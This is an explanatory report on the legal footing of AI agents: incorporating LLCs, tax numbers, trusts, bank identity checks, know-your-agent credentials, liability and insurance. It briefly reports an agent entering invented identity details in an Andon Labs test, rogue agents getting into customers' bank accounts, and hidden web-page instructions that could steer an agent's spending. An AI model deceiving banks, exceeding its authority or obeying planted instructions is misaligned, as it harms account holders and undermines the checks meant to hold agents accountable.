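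Nearly all of this comes from ClawBank, which sells the service Manfred used. JBizNews attributes the story to ClawBank's May 1 post on X. In that post, ClawBank identified the company as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio, said that Manfred had formed it without any direct instruction, and advertised that other agents could now launch companies through ClawBank. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* treats the incorporation as a claim.

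The claim could mean that no human typed anything, which is plausible because today's agents can fill in forms. It could also mean that no human was legally involved, but that conflicts with the rules for each of the documents.

The first document is the company's articles. Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to execute them, and the company's statutory agent, who receives its legal papers, must sign an acceptance. If Manfred submitted the articles, the obvious reading is that it acted as somebody's tool, much as Tally accepts a sale for its owner. The person behind the filing could itself be a company.

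The rule for the tax number is stricter, because a company cannot be the responsible party. Under the IRS instructions, if the application needs a signature, a responsible and authorised member or officer must also sign it for an unincorporated organisation such as an LLC.

Claw Times (2026) reports that Manfred used the online form and received the number in seconds. If so, the application almost certainly contained a human's taxpayer number, because the form requires one. Otherwise, somebody entered false information, which the IRS warns can lead to penalties. The quick response shows that the application passed the checks at that point, not that the IRS had accepted an AI as the responsible party.

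It is also not unusual for someone else to fill in the application. A notice from the IRS (2019) confirms that tax professionals can complete it for their clients. Manfred may have usefully done this work in a few seconds, but it would still have been acting for a human client.

Other reports mention a human. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* (2026) states that Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor and would be legally responsible if the company broke a contract or harmed someone. This is weak evidence, because the post shows no document and also claims no human was "in the financial loop". Claw Times says that US law permits an AI to incorporate a company if a human co-signs the initial filing. It also says that Manfred owns the company, which cannot be right because Manfred cannot own property.

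A guarantor is also different from the responsible party. A guarantor promises to pay if the company does not, and forming an Ohio LLC does not require a guarantor. If Conder did give a guarantee, he took on more liability than an LLC's owner normally has. Either way, the company needed a human as its responsible party to get a tax number.

According to JBizNews, Manfred's online manifesto mentioned a bank account before the company was registered in Ohio. Any account that existed then must have been in someone else's name. Deposit insurance protects a depositor if the bank fails, regardless of who runs the depositor's business, so it does not show who controlled the account.

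Manfred was therefore most likely a human-backed agent that did an unusually large share of the paperwork. The articles filed in Ohio would show who signed them. The tax application is confidential, but ClawBank could settle the matter by publishing it with the taxpayer number removed. A log proving that Manfred completed every field would not be enough. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that technical records can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

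Similar services are more open about the human's role. According to Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, its agent can form an LLC, but a human beneficial owner has to pass an identity check. In *Clawprint*, Labasky offers to form LLCs for agents "with human sponsor oversight".

### The tax number and the memberless company

The responsible-party rule is also a practical problem for Bayern's company, even if he is right about the LLC statutes. A founder could obtain the tax number before withdrawing, but the company would then have nobody to name as its new responsible party.

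His alternatives don't solve this. Two LLCs that own each other still have no human in control. In the company with 1,000 powerless members, no member can direct the company's money, so none fits the definition of a responsible party. The more human control a founder removes, the harder it is to name a responsible party truthfully.

The rule was looser when Bayern first published the idea. Until May 2019, according to the IRS notice, a company could use its own tax number to obtain numbers for other companies. An algorithm in control of one company might have used that company's number to apply for the next one. Each new company now needs a human as its responsible party. The IRS also issues only one number per responsible party per day, which would slow down anyone trying to create companies in bulk.

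None of this makes a memberless company impossible. Bayern's argument concerns whether the company exists in law and can own property, and the lack of a tax number does not settle that. But without one, the company cannot open an ordinary business account, so it would own its income in theory but have trouble receiving it. Bayern notes that a promoter could also give a false name for a member. LoPucki's point that governments know little about who controls a company applies here too, but the company would last only until somebody checked the name.

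### Could a trust hold money for an AI?

In a trust, one person, the trustee, legally owns property but must use it for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. A trust might seem suited to an AI agent because the beneficiary does not have to manage the property. For instance, a trustee can look after money for a baby.

An AI cannot be the trustee because it cannot own the assets or answer for them in court. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* observes that the AI's supposed duty to the beneficiary is only an instruction in its prompt.

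Tally also cannot be an ordinary beneficiary. A private trust generally needs a beneficiary who can enforce it, because otherwise nobody would have the right to object if the trustee kept the money. A baby meets this requirement because it is a legal person and an adult can sue on its behalf. Nobody can do this for Tally, because Tally has no rights to enforce. A trust simply "for Tally" would therefore probably fail, and the money would normally go back to the person who provided it.

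Some trusts are valid without a beneficiary who can enforce them. A public official can enforce a charitable trust, but the trust has to benefit the public, not one piece of software. Many US states also allow trusts for the care of a pet, with a human to enforce them, and some allow trusts for other non-charitable purposes for a limited time. A lawyer could try to use one of these purpose trusts to pay for an AI model's servers, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept that purpose. Even if it did, the trustee would own the money, and another human, not the model, would have the right to enforce the trust.

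The trust would not avoid the tax rules either. According to the IRS, the responsible party for a trust is usually the person who set it up or owns it. Some simple trusts do not need their own tax number, but only if the trustee gives payers that person's name and taxpayer number.

No major AI developer is known to have promised to set money aside for one of its models. However, the creator of Truth Terminal, a chatbot associated with valuable crypto tokens, has described plans for an organization to hold the chatbot's assets. If a developer made such a promise without creating a trust, the money would still belong to the developer. The developer could change its mind, and its creditors could take the money if it went bankrupt.

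Salib and Goldstein's argument for peace through trade depends on payments that the other side cannot take back at will. A purpose trust with an independent trustee and enforcer would come closer to that than a developer's promise, because the developer could no longer cancel the payment alone. The AI would still have to rely on the trustee and enforcer to do their jobs.

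## Why can't an agent open a bank account, and what are the new accounts for agents?

An AI agent cannot open a bank account in its own name because a US bank must identify each customer as a person, and the law does not count an agent as one. The accounts that some firms now sell for agents each belong to a human or a company that lets an agent use the account.

The main federal rule is section 1020.220 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*). It requires banks to have a written program for identifying customers and sets the minimum that the program must contain. A bank can ask for more, so two banks may treat the same applicant differently.

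### Who counts as the customer?

FindLaw's *Definitions* gives the first meaning of "customer" as a person that opens a new account. "Person" covers humans, corporations, partnerships, trusts and associations, and the list in the eCFR ends with "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". No US state is known to recognise an AI agent as a legal personality. If one did, that phrase would probably let the agent become a bank customer without any change to the banking rules.

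The definition also covers accounts for those who cannot be customers themselves. An individual who opens an account for a minor, or for "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club", is the customer. The second description fits an AI agent well. If Tally's owner asked a bank to open an account for Tally, the bank would treat the owner as the customer and check the owner's identity. A lawyer could argue that software is not an "entity", but then the owner would be a person opening an account, the bank would make the same check, and the balance would still belong to the owner.

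A person who already has an account at the bank does not count as a new customer, as long as the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are. Tally's owner could therefore open a second account in their own name for the agent's business without repeating the whole check.

### Four facts about the customer

Before opening an account, the bank must normally collect four facts, which differ slightly between humans and companies.

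| Fact | A human | A company | Tally alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Required | Required | It has a name, but no official record of it |
| Date of birth | Required | Not required | None |
| Address | Usually a home or business street address | A principal place of business, local office or other physical location | None of its own |
| Identification number | A taxpayer number or, for a foreigner, a number such as a passport's | A taxpayer number or, for a foreign business without one, official documents showing that it exists | None |

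The rule lets a bank open an account for a customer that has applied for a taxpayer number but not yet received it, if the bank first confirms the application. A bank that makes a new company wait for its number before applying for an account is therefore following its own policy, which is stricter than the federal minimum. According to the law firm Davis Polk, many banks have also been able to get the number from a third party instead of the customer since June 2025. Neither option helps Tally, which has no number and cannot apply for one.

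The bank must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens. It must form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The bank may look at a passport or driver's licence for a human, and at certified articles of incorporation or a business licence for a company. It can also use other methods, such as contacting the customer, comparing the details with a credit bureau's records or checking references with other banks.

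Federal law therefore does not require a photo ID from every customer, though many banks do. This is little help to an agent, because most of the alternatives depend on records about an existing person.

An agent could enter invented details, as Gemini 4 Neon did in the Andon Labs test, but the bank would still have to verify them. The bank's program must set out when to refuse an account, how much a customer can use one during the checks, when to close it and when to report the matter to the government. Models struggled to pass identity checks in published evaluations of AI autonomy, such as the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025), but they have become much more capable since. An agent that passed with a false identity would have deceived the bank, which could close the account if it found out.

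### Finding the human behind a company

A wrapper company can be the bank's customer without a date of birth, because it can have a name, an address and a taxpayer number. But eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* separately requires the bank to identify the humans behind the company.

Under the ownership test, the bank must identify each individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of the company, so there can be at most four. Under the control test, it must identify one individual with significant responsibility for controlling, managing or directing the company, such as a chief executive or a managing member. It then verifies their identities much as it would a human customer's.

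If Tally's owner put Running Unattended into an LLC, the owner would hold all of it and would normally be its managing member, so one person would satisfy both tests. The company would be the customer, but the bank would check the owner's identity.

More complicated structures do not avoid this. If five friends each own 20% of a company, nobody meets the ownership test. The rule allows for that by requiring the name of each such individual "if any". The control test does not include those words, so the bank still needs the name of one human who runs the company. Bayern's company with 1,000 powerless members and his company with no members would both get past the ownership test but have trouble with the control test. A nonprofit is exempt from the ownership test but must still name someone in control. If a trust owns 25% or more of the company, the bank treats the trustee as the beneficial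 owner.

Naming a human as the person in control can be honest even when Tally makes the decisions, because the test refers to significant responsibility for controlling or directing the company, and someone can have that without choosing the price of a guide. An owner who can rewrite Tally's instructions or shut it down probably qualifies. Giving a friend a title without any power probably wouldn't meet the test.

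An agent can fill in the form, but the individual who opens the account must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the information about the owners is accurate. The bank may rely on this certification unless it knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on it, but it must still verify the identity of each person named.

Some customers are exempt from the whole rule, including regulated banks, insurance companies and companies with publicly traded shares. These already answer to a regulator in some other way. A small company set up for an agent is unlikely to be exempt.

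The government has reduced how often banks must check a company's owners. Banks used to have to identify the owners every time a company opened another account. Mayer Brown's *More is Not Always Better* (2026) explains that a February 13 order from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN (2026), now requires this only when a company opens its first account and in certain other cases, such as when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information. A company run by an agent could now open several accounts at one bank after a single check of its owner.

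On November 17, FinCEN proposed to make that change permanent, as WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports. The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a beneficial owner's Social Security number. The IRS accepts either number from a company's responsible party, so a founder with only an individual taxpayer number could get a tax number for an agent's company but then have trouble opening its bank account. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

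The bank's check has also become more important because the administration has eliminated most reporting of beneficial owners in the United States, as Sanneh (2026) notes in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*. Apart from the tax application, the bank's check may be the first time anyone asks who is behind a new company, and banks can only ask companies that want an account.

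### After the account opens

The bank must check whether the customer is on any official list of known or suspected terrorists. The monitoring rule in the eCFR also requires it to identify and report suspicious transactions and, depending on the risk, to keep its information about the customer and any beneficial owners up to date.

An honest agent could attract the bank's attention. If Tally made 300 small payments to advertisers overnight, they might look strange for a one-person publishing business. The owner could explain them, and would probably have less trouble if they had told the bank about Tally in advance. If the owner had disappeared, the bank might restrict or close the account, so an abandoned account is unreliable for an ownerless agent, even if it works for months.

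Brokers and mutual funds must also identify their customers, and a proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would extend the requirement to stablecoin issuers.

### The EU and the UK

European rules lead to the same result. Under the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a bank must identify its customer and, if the customer is a company, the individuals who own or control more than 25% of it. If the bank cannot find any such individuals, it identifies the senior person who manages the company instead. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, sets the threshold at 25% or more and also has banks identify senior managers when they find no such owner.

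A UK wrapper company would need a human even before it applied for a bank account, because every UK company must have at least one human director. Since November 2025, new directors have also had to verify their identity with Companies House, which keeps the company register. EU law gives consumers a right to a basic bank account, but it defines a consumer as a human.

### Digital identity for humans

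On September 8, 2026, US regulators clarified how banks can use digital identity documents. The NCUA (2026), which supervises credit unions, published the guidance jointly with FinCEN and the banking agencies. It covers "verifiable digital credentials", such as the mobile driver's licences that some states issue. Each credential contains information about an individual and the issuer's digital signature. It works only on a particular device, and the holder unlocks it with a PIN, a password or a physical feature such as a fingerprint.

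A bank may accept a government-issued credential as identification if it has the technology to read it and the credential meets the usual conditions, including a photograph or similar safeguard, but it is not required to. The guidance covers human customers and changes no legal requirement. It could speed up the identity check for Tally's owner, but it wouldn't help Tally itself, because no state issues driver's licences to software.

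Banks may also use credentials from private issuers as one way to verify a customer. The bank is then responsible for ensuring that the issuer authenticates people as strictly as the bank would. This might create a small opportunity for companies that want to issue credentials to agents, but it is limited because the bank would still need to know the true identity of its customer, the person or company behind the agent.

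Other countries have gone further with digital identity for people. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) describes the BankID systems in Sweden and Norway and Singapore's Singpass, which people already use to prove who they are online. EU member states must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and banks must accept it by 2027, although the European Commission doubts that every country will be on time. These systems could later help an agent prove whom it works for.

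### What firms sell as an account for an agent

Meow lets an agent complete the application for a business account, but a human then has to pass the identity check and grant the agent its permissions. This fits the federal rules well, since they do not specify who enters the company's address but do require an individual to vouch for its owners.

Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, has a product that gives an agent set powers over a merchant's account. The merchant is the customer, and the agent is a user with limited access.

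The business owns the money in both cases. If the human withdrew the agent's permissions, the agent would lose access and the business would keep the balance. The business's creditors could claim that balance, and the business or its owners would owe tax on the profit. An employee with a company card is in a similar position, except that the employee also gets a salary.

The permissions still greatly affect how independently an agent can work. An owner might let Tally only see the balance, or let it prepare payments for the owner to approve. With wider powers, Tally could pay suppliers up to a monthly limit without approval. In principle, the owner could let it spend everything in the account.

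Giving an agent its own permissions also helps the provider, which can then record whether the agent or the customer made each payment and can cut off the agent without locking out the customer. Neither is possible if the agent logs in with the customer's password.

### Why banks shut out agents in October 2026

By late October, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had restricted or blocked outside agents' access, according to Daly. This followed reports that rogue agents had got into customers' bank accounts without authorisation. The banks said they had difficulty telling whether a customer had authorised an agent's activity.

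A correct password is reasonable evidence that the customer is present and wants to make the payments that follow. It is much weaker evidence when an agent uses it. An agent asked to check a balance might misunderstand and move money. The bank could see the same login and clicks as if the customer had asked for the transfer, and it might then face a dispute over who should bear the loss.

Andrew Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, which develops authentication standards. He thinks banks are right to limit or block agents until the agents have verifiable credentials. His organisation would benefit if banks wanted such credentials, but the problem he describes is real.

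None of the banks is known to have published figures on how well its restrictions work. Their own explanation suggests the restrictions will be incomplete. A bank can easily turn away an agent that identifies itself, but an agent working through the customer's own browser may look much like the customer. A stricter filter would catch more agents but also lock out some humans. The restrictions are therefore likely to have most effect on established companies that do not want a conflict with a large bank, and less on individuals who let an agent use their computer.

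Such a block makes a human-backed agent less convenient to run but does not cut off the income. At a business like Running Unattended, card payments would still go through Stripe, which could still send the proceeds to the bank. Tally could not log in to pay a supplier from the account, so the owner would have to make the payment, give Tally a prepaid card (as the owner has done) or move to a provider that allows agents.

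### The regulator's guide for examiners

On November 4, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), its first guide to help examiners assess how banks use AI. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, including the ordinary systems that banks already have.

The OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. It suggests that a bank could apply stronger controls where an agent's failure or misuse would do more harm, however simple or advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By that standard, the bank should worry more about how much Tally can spend than how intelligent it is.

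The guide is mostly about AI that banks use themselves, but its part on resilience also mentions outside agents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank's plans for detecting, containing and recovering from failures may cover external agents that interact with the bank "through bank channels". In the law firm's reading, the guide creates no enforceable standards. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, agrees that it is not binding but adds that banks typically follow such guidance closely.

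Banks therefore remain free to admit or refuse outside agents. A bank that wanted to admit them could use the guide's distinction between a human who approves an action in advance and one who monitors the system and can intervene. For example, it might let Tally pay a $15 domain bill while the owner monitors, but require the owner's approval before a $5,000 transfer.

### What "know your agent" schemes verify

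Know-your-agent schemes are proposed checks that tie an AI agent to a verified person or company and to the powers it has been given. They would give banks the information that banks lacked in October. Shikiar's version starts with a secure digital identity for the human. The agent could then show that this person had authorised it to do certain things within set limits, and others could audit what it did. The FIDO Alliance is working on the identity part with several other standards bodies, including the OpenID Foundation and the World Wide Web Consortium.

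Suppose Tally's bank joined such a scheme. Tally would sign each payment request with a secret key. The bank would check the signature with the matching public key, and a register would link that key to Tally's owner, who had already passed an identity check. The bank would also check a signed authorisation, which might let Tally pay its domain registrar and two advertising companies up to $100 a month until the end of the year. A $15 payment to the registrar would go through. The bank would refuse a $5,000 transfer to a stranger, even if the stranger had tricked Tally into requesting it. If the owner cancelled the authorisation, the bank would refuse payments to the registrar too.

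Some payment and technology companies have already built parts of this. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets an online shop check that Visa has approved a visiting agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records a user's instructions in signed "mandates" that a seller can check. Both are mainly meant to help agents buy things for people, and neither replaces the identity checks on a seller.

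A valid credential also doesn't show that the agent is acting sensibly. Hidden instructions on a web page could persuade Tally to spend its whole $100 on worthless advertisements from an approved company, and every payment would be within its authority. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security specialists, told Daly that auditors of AI agents need to test the whole sequence of actions as well as the individual steps.

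Agents also change more easily than people do. Dimitriadis advises companies to reassess their controls when they update an agent's model, connect a new tool, change its prompt or widen its powers, with more scrutiny for riskier changes. If Tally's owner replaced the underlying model, Tally might behave quite differently while signing with the same key. A scheme could require a new credential after every change, but that would burden businesses that update their agents every week. Without that requirement, the credential would be better evidence of who is responsible for Tally than of how Tally will behave.

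That may be enough for a bank that mainly wants to know whom to contact. It would help delegated and human-backed agents, which have someone to name. An ownerless agent could also sign its requests, but the bank could not trace its key to a person.

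## Who pays when an agent causes a loss, and can it be insured?

The person or company that runs an AI agent usually has to pay for the losses it causes. They can buy insurance against those losses, although some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. An agent that no person or company runs cannot pay damages or buy insurance.

Suppose Tally starts to sell research reports as well as its $39 guide. A furniture importer pays $200 for a report on import duties. The report lists the rate for a type of chair as 5%, but the correct rate is 15%. The importer sets its prices using the 5% rate and brings in $200,000 worth of chairs. It then owes $20,000 more in duty than it planned for, and it is too late to charge its customers more.

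### Suing the owner

The importer's contract is with Tally's owner, so the importer would probably claim breach of contract first. If the terms of sale promised accurate rates, the owner broke that promise, however carefully Tally worked. Without such a promise, a court would probably ask whether the owner had taken reasonable care. The terms might also limit the owner's liability to the $200 price, and courts often enforce such limits between businesses.

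The importer could also sue for negligent misstatement, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who relies on it. The best-known chatbot example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two tickets, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

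Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, its statement was false or misleading, it was careless in making the statement, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all five points and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website.

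Tally's owner would have the same trouble blaming Tally, but could contest whether the importer's reliance was reasonable and whether the owner was careless. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another, but a business importing $200,000 worth of chairs might be expected to look at the government's own list of duties. On carelessness, an owner who had Tally compare every rate with the official list would have a better defence than one who let it write from memory. The tribunal did not explain how much checking would have been enough for Air Canada.

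The decision has other limits as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. The tribunal also did not decide whether a clear disclaimer would have worked, because Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them.

If the owner had put Running Unattended into an LLC, the importer would sue the company. If the company had only $250, the importer would collect $250 of a $20,000 judgment unless it could also hold the owner personally liable. An LLC does not protect its owner from liability for the owner's own negligence, so the importer might look for evidence that the owner was negligent, for example by ignoring earlier complaints about wrong rates.

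### The model's developer and the payment company

The company that developed Tally's underlying model has no contract with the importer, and US courts are generally reluctant to let a party with no contract recover a purely financial loss in negligence. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless, but it usually does not cover purely financial losses either. It is also unsettled whether an AI model counts as a product in US law.

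An owner who has paid the importer might try to recover the money from the developer. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* states that vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees, but it gives no source, and contracts vary. Under such a cap, an owner who paid $100 a month for the model could recover at most $1,200.

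The importer would have an even weaker claim against Stripe, which only processed the payment and said nothing about chairs. The importer might get its $200 back by disputing the card payment, but that would not recover the $20,000.

### What changes in the EU in December 2026

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates the EU's product liability rules and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. A person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

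A European importer still could not use the directive to recover the $20,000, because it compensates only humans, not companies. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, and any financial losses that follow from these, but not financial loss alone. It also does not cover a wrong number in a report, because its preamble, which Lexaris reproduces, states that information is not a product and that the rules therefore do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

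The directive would be more useful if Tally deleted a customer's family photographs. The customer could claim against the manufacturer, a term that covers developers of AI systems. It might also cover Tally's owner, because it includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A court must presume a defect if the customer shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability through its terms of sale, but it can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

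A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault caused the harm. The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on the proposal, and formally withdrew it in October 2025 through its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend on each country's law.

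### If nobody owns the agent

Suppose instead that an ownerless agent sold the same report for $200 in stablecoins. The importer has nobody to sue for breach of contract. It could argue that whoever released the agent was careless to do so, but it would have to identify that person and connect a decision made perhaps years ago to one wrong duty rate. The developer would have the same defences as before. If the agent runs on free software that volunteers wrote outside any business, the EU directive does not apply to that software.

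The agent's wallet might contain enough to pay. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons, but most do so only when a government or law enforcement agency asks. The importer would first have to persuade a court to act against property with no known owner. If the wallet is empty, the importer can't collect anything from the agent, and making the agent a legal person would not change that.

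The EU directive allows member states to compensate victims who cannot find a solvent defendant through special schemes, preferably without public money. But these schemes are optional and cover only the kinds of damage that the directive recognises, so the importer would get nothing.

### When an agent pays too much

Agents can also cause losses by spending money. In the United States, who bears the loss depends on the account.

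| How the agent pays | Main rule | Who probably bears the loss if it exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer's bank account or debit card | Regulation E | The consumer, until they tell the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments |
| A consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | The consumer, though the seller often pays if the purchase was not as agreed |
| A business's bank account | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The business, if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith |
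| Stablecoins | No equivalent rule | Whoever's money the agent spent |

Regulation E normally protects consumers well against unauthorised payments. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a consumer who reports one within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a report within 60 days, and after that there is no limit on the consumer's loss. The bank has to prove that a payment was authorised.

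The protection largely disappears if the consumer gave someone else access. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, includes the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is "fully liable" for those payments until the consumer notifies the bank. Suppose a shopper gives an agent a debit card and asks for a laptop under $500, and the agent buys one for $1,200. If the law treats the agent like the co-worker, the shopper bears the whole cost. If a thief had used the card and the shopper had reported it the next day, the shopper would have lost at most $50.

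Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the question "largely settled", because customers who hand over a password are responsible for what follows, whether they give it to a human or an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks it is unclear. The rule about co-workers refers to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human or an organisation, and an agent is neither. But this may not help the shopper, because an unauthorised payment must also come from a "person other than the consumer". If software is not a person, the payment might count as the shopper's own. So Goodwin is probably right about an agent that makes an honest mistake.

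Who bears the loss is less clear when a criminal tricks the agent. Regulation E protects a consumer if a criminal obtains their card or password by fraud, but here the criminal may have persuaded the agent to use them without ever obtaining either.

Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), has the opposite concern, that banks may have to pay for agents' mistakes. Regulation E also holds banks responsible for certain "errors", including an "incorrect" transfer. A bank that sent exactly the amount the agent requested would have a good argument that the transfer was not incorrect. Still, Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) found no CFPB guidance on AI agents as of November.

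Card networks have begun writing their own rules. Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling payment disputes, reports that Visa's rules of October 24 make a cardholder responsible for anything done by the company that provides the payment agent. The rules do not create a new dispute procedure. A private rule cannot remove a consumer's rights under federal law. If a shopper's agent bought Tally's guide by mistake and the shopper claimed that the guide was not as described, Tally's owner might well have to refund the $39. Goodwin warns that a seller with too many such disputes can lose its payment processor.

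Tally's own spending probably falls outside Regulation E, which covers accounts that people set up mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If someone tricked Tally into sending $5,000 from the business's account, the owner would probably bear the loss.

The least settled question is whether the owner could then recover the loss from the company that provided the agent. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, which meets every instruction but leaves the passenger too little time to clear customs. The passenger could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the provider could answer that nobody had said so. A court would have to decide from the instructions and the records. On November 11 the European Commission proposed a law that would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask before every purchase, before some purchases or never.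 The proposal would reduce such disputes, but it would cover only agents that buy for consumers.

### What an insurer needs

An insurance policy is a contract, so the customer must be a legal person. The customer must also stand to lose something. Otherwise the policy would be a bet, and the customer would have no reason to prevent the loss. Tally's owner meets both conditions, but Tally meets neither. An ownerless agent that depends on its wallet to keep running arguably has something to lose, but it still can't sign the policy.

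The insurer also has to estimate how often losses will happen. Suppose one agent in 200 causes a $20,000 loss each year. The expected cost is $100 per agent, so an insurer might charge $150. With 10,000 customers, it would collect $1.5 million and expect to pay out about $1 million. But nobody has many years of claims to calculate that rate from, and an agent's record may be of little use for predicting losses after its owner replaces the model.

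Finally, the losses must not all happen at once. If the 10,000 agents fail independently, the insurer can expect about 50 claims a year, and rarely more than 70. But many may use the same model. If a faulty update to that model caused one in ten of the agents to make a $20,000 mistake, the insurer would owe $20 million. It can reduce this risk by limiting the payment per customer or the number of customers who use one model, or by excluding losses caused by AI.

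### The exclusions since January 2026

Many US insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which belongs to the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 they have been able to add three optional exclusions to general liability policies, which cover a business against claims for injury, damaged property and harms such as libel in an advertisement. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

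- CG 40 47 excludes all three kinds of harm if they arise out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the third kind, which insurers call personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work.

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text and code. This definition clearly includes the model behind Tally. If Tally wrote assembly instructions for a chair and the chair collapsed under a customer, CG 40 47 could leave Tally's owner without cover.

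These forms would make little difference to the importer's claim, because an ordinary general liability policy usually does not cover a purely financial loss. The owner would need errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. The law firm Fenwick says the version for technology companies could cover liability for software errors.

Some insurers are also narrowing that cover. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions policies and policies that protect company directors. It excludes claims over content that the customer created with AI, which would include Tally's report. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, quotes an actual policy that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI. The firm says customers may be able to negotiate such wording.

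Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusion forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions and expected rapid adoption. She also expected some insurers to charge more for AI instead of excluding it, because strict exclusions could drive customers away. A policy that doesn't mention AI may cover it by default, which insurers call "silent" cover. No major court case has tested the exclusions.

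Insurers have a reason to be cautious, because AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher. But the two largest categories that Insurance Journal reported were patent and copyright claims, so the increase is a poor measure of how often agents give customers bad information.

### Policies written for AI

Some insurers have instead designed policies for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can cover losses if an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and independent audits.

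Testing partly makes up for the missing loss history. An insurer could give Tally 1,000 questions about import duties and count the errors before setting a price. It could also require a new test whenever the owner changes the model. This works best for an agent with a narrow job. If an agent might also start selling medical advice, a test on import duties would reveal little about how good that advice would be.

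In all of these arrangements, the customer is the business that sells or uses the AI. No insurer is known to cover an agent that has no owner.

### Does missing cover keep agents out of business?

There is little evidence that a lack of insurance holds back most online businesses that use agents. US law does not generally require insurance to sell a digital guide or a report. American Banker cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had mature arrangements for governing them. These figures do not show whether the companies carried out those plans or how many were insured. Many may still have "silent" cover, under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Others may not discover an exclusion until they renew a policy or make a claim, so the full effect of exclusions may not have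 appeared yet.

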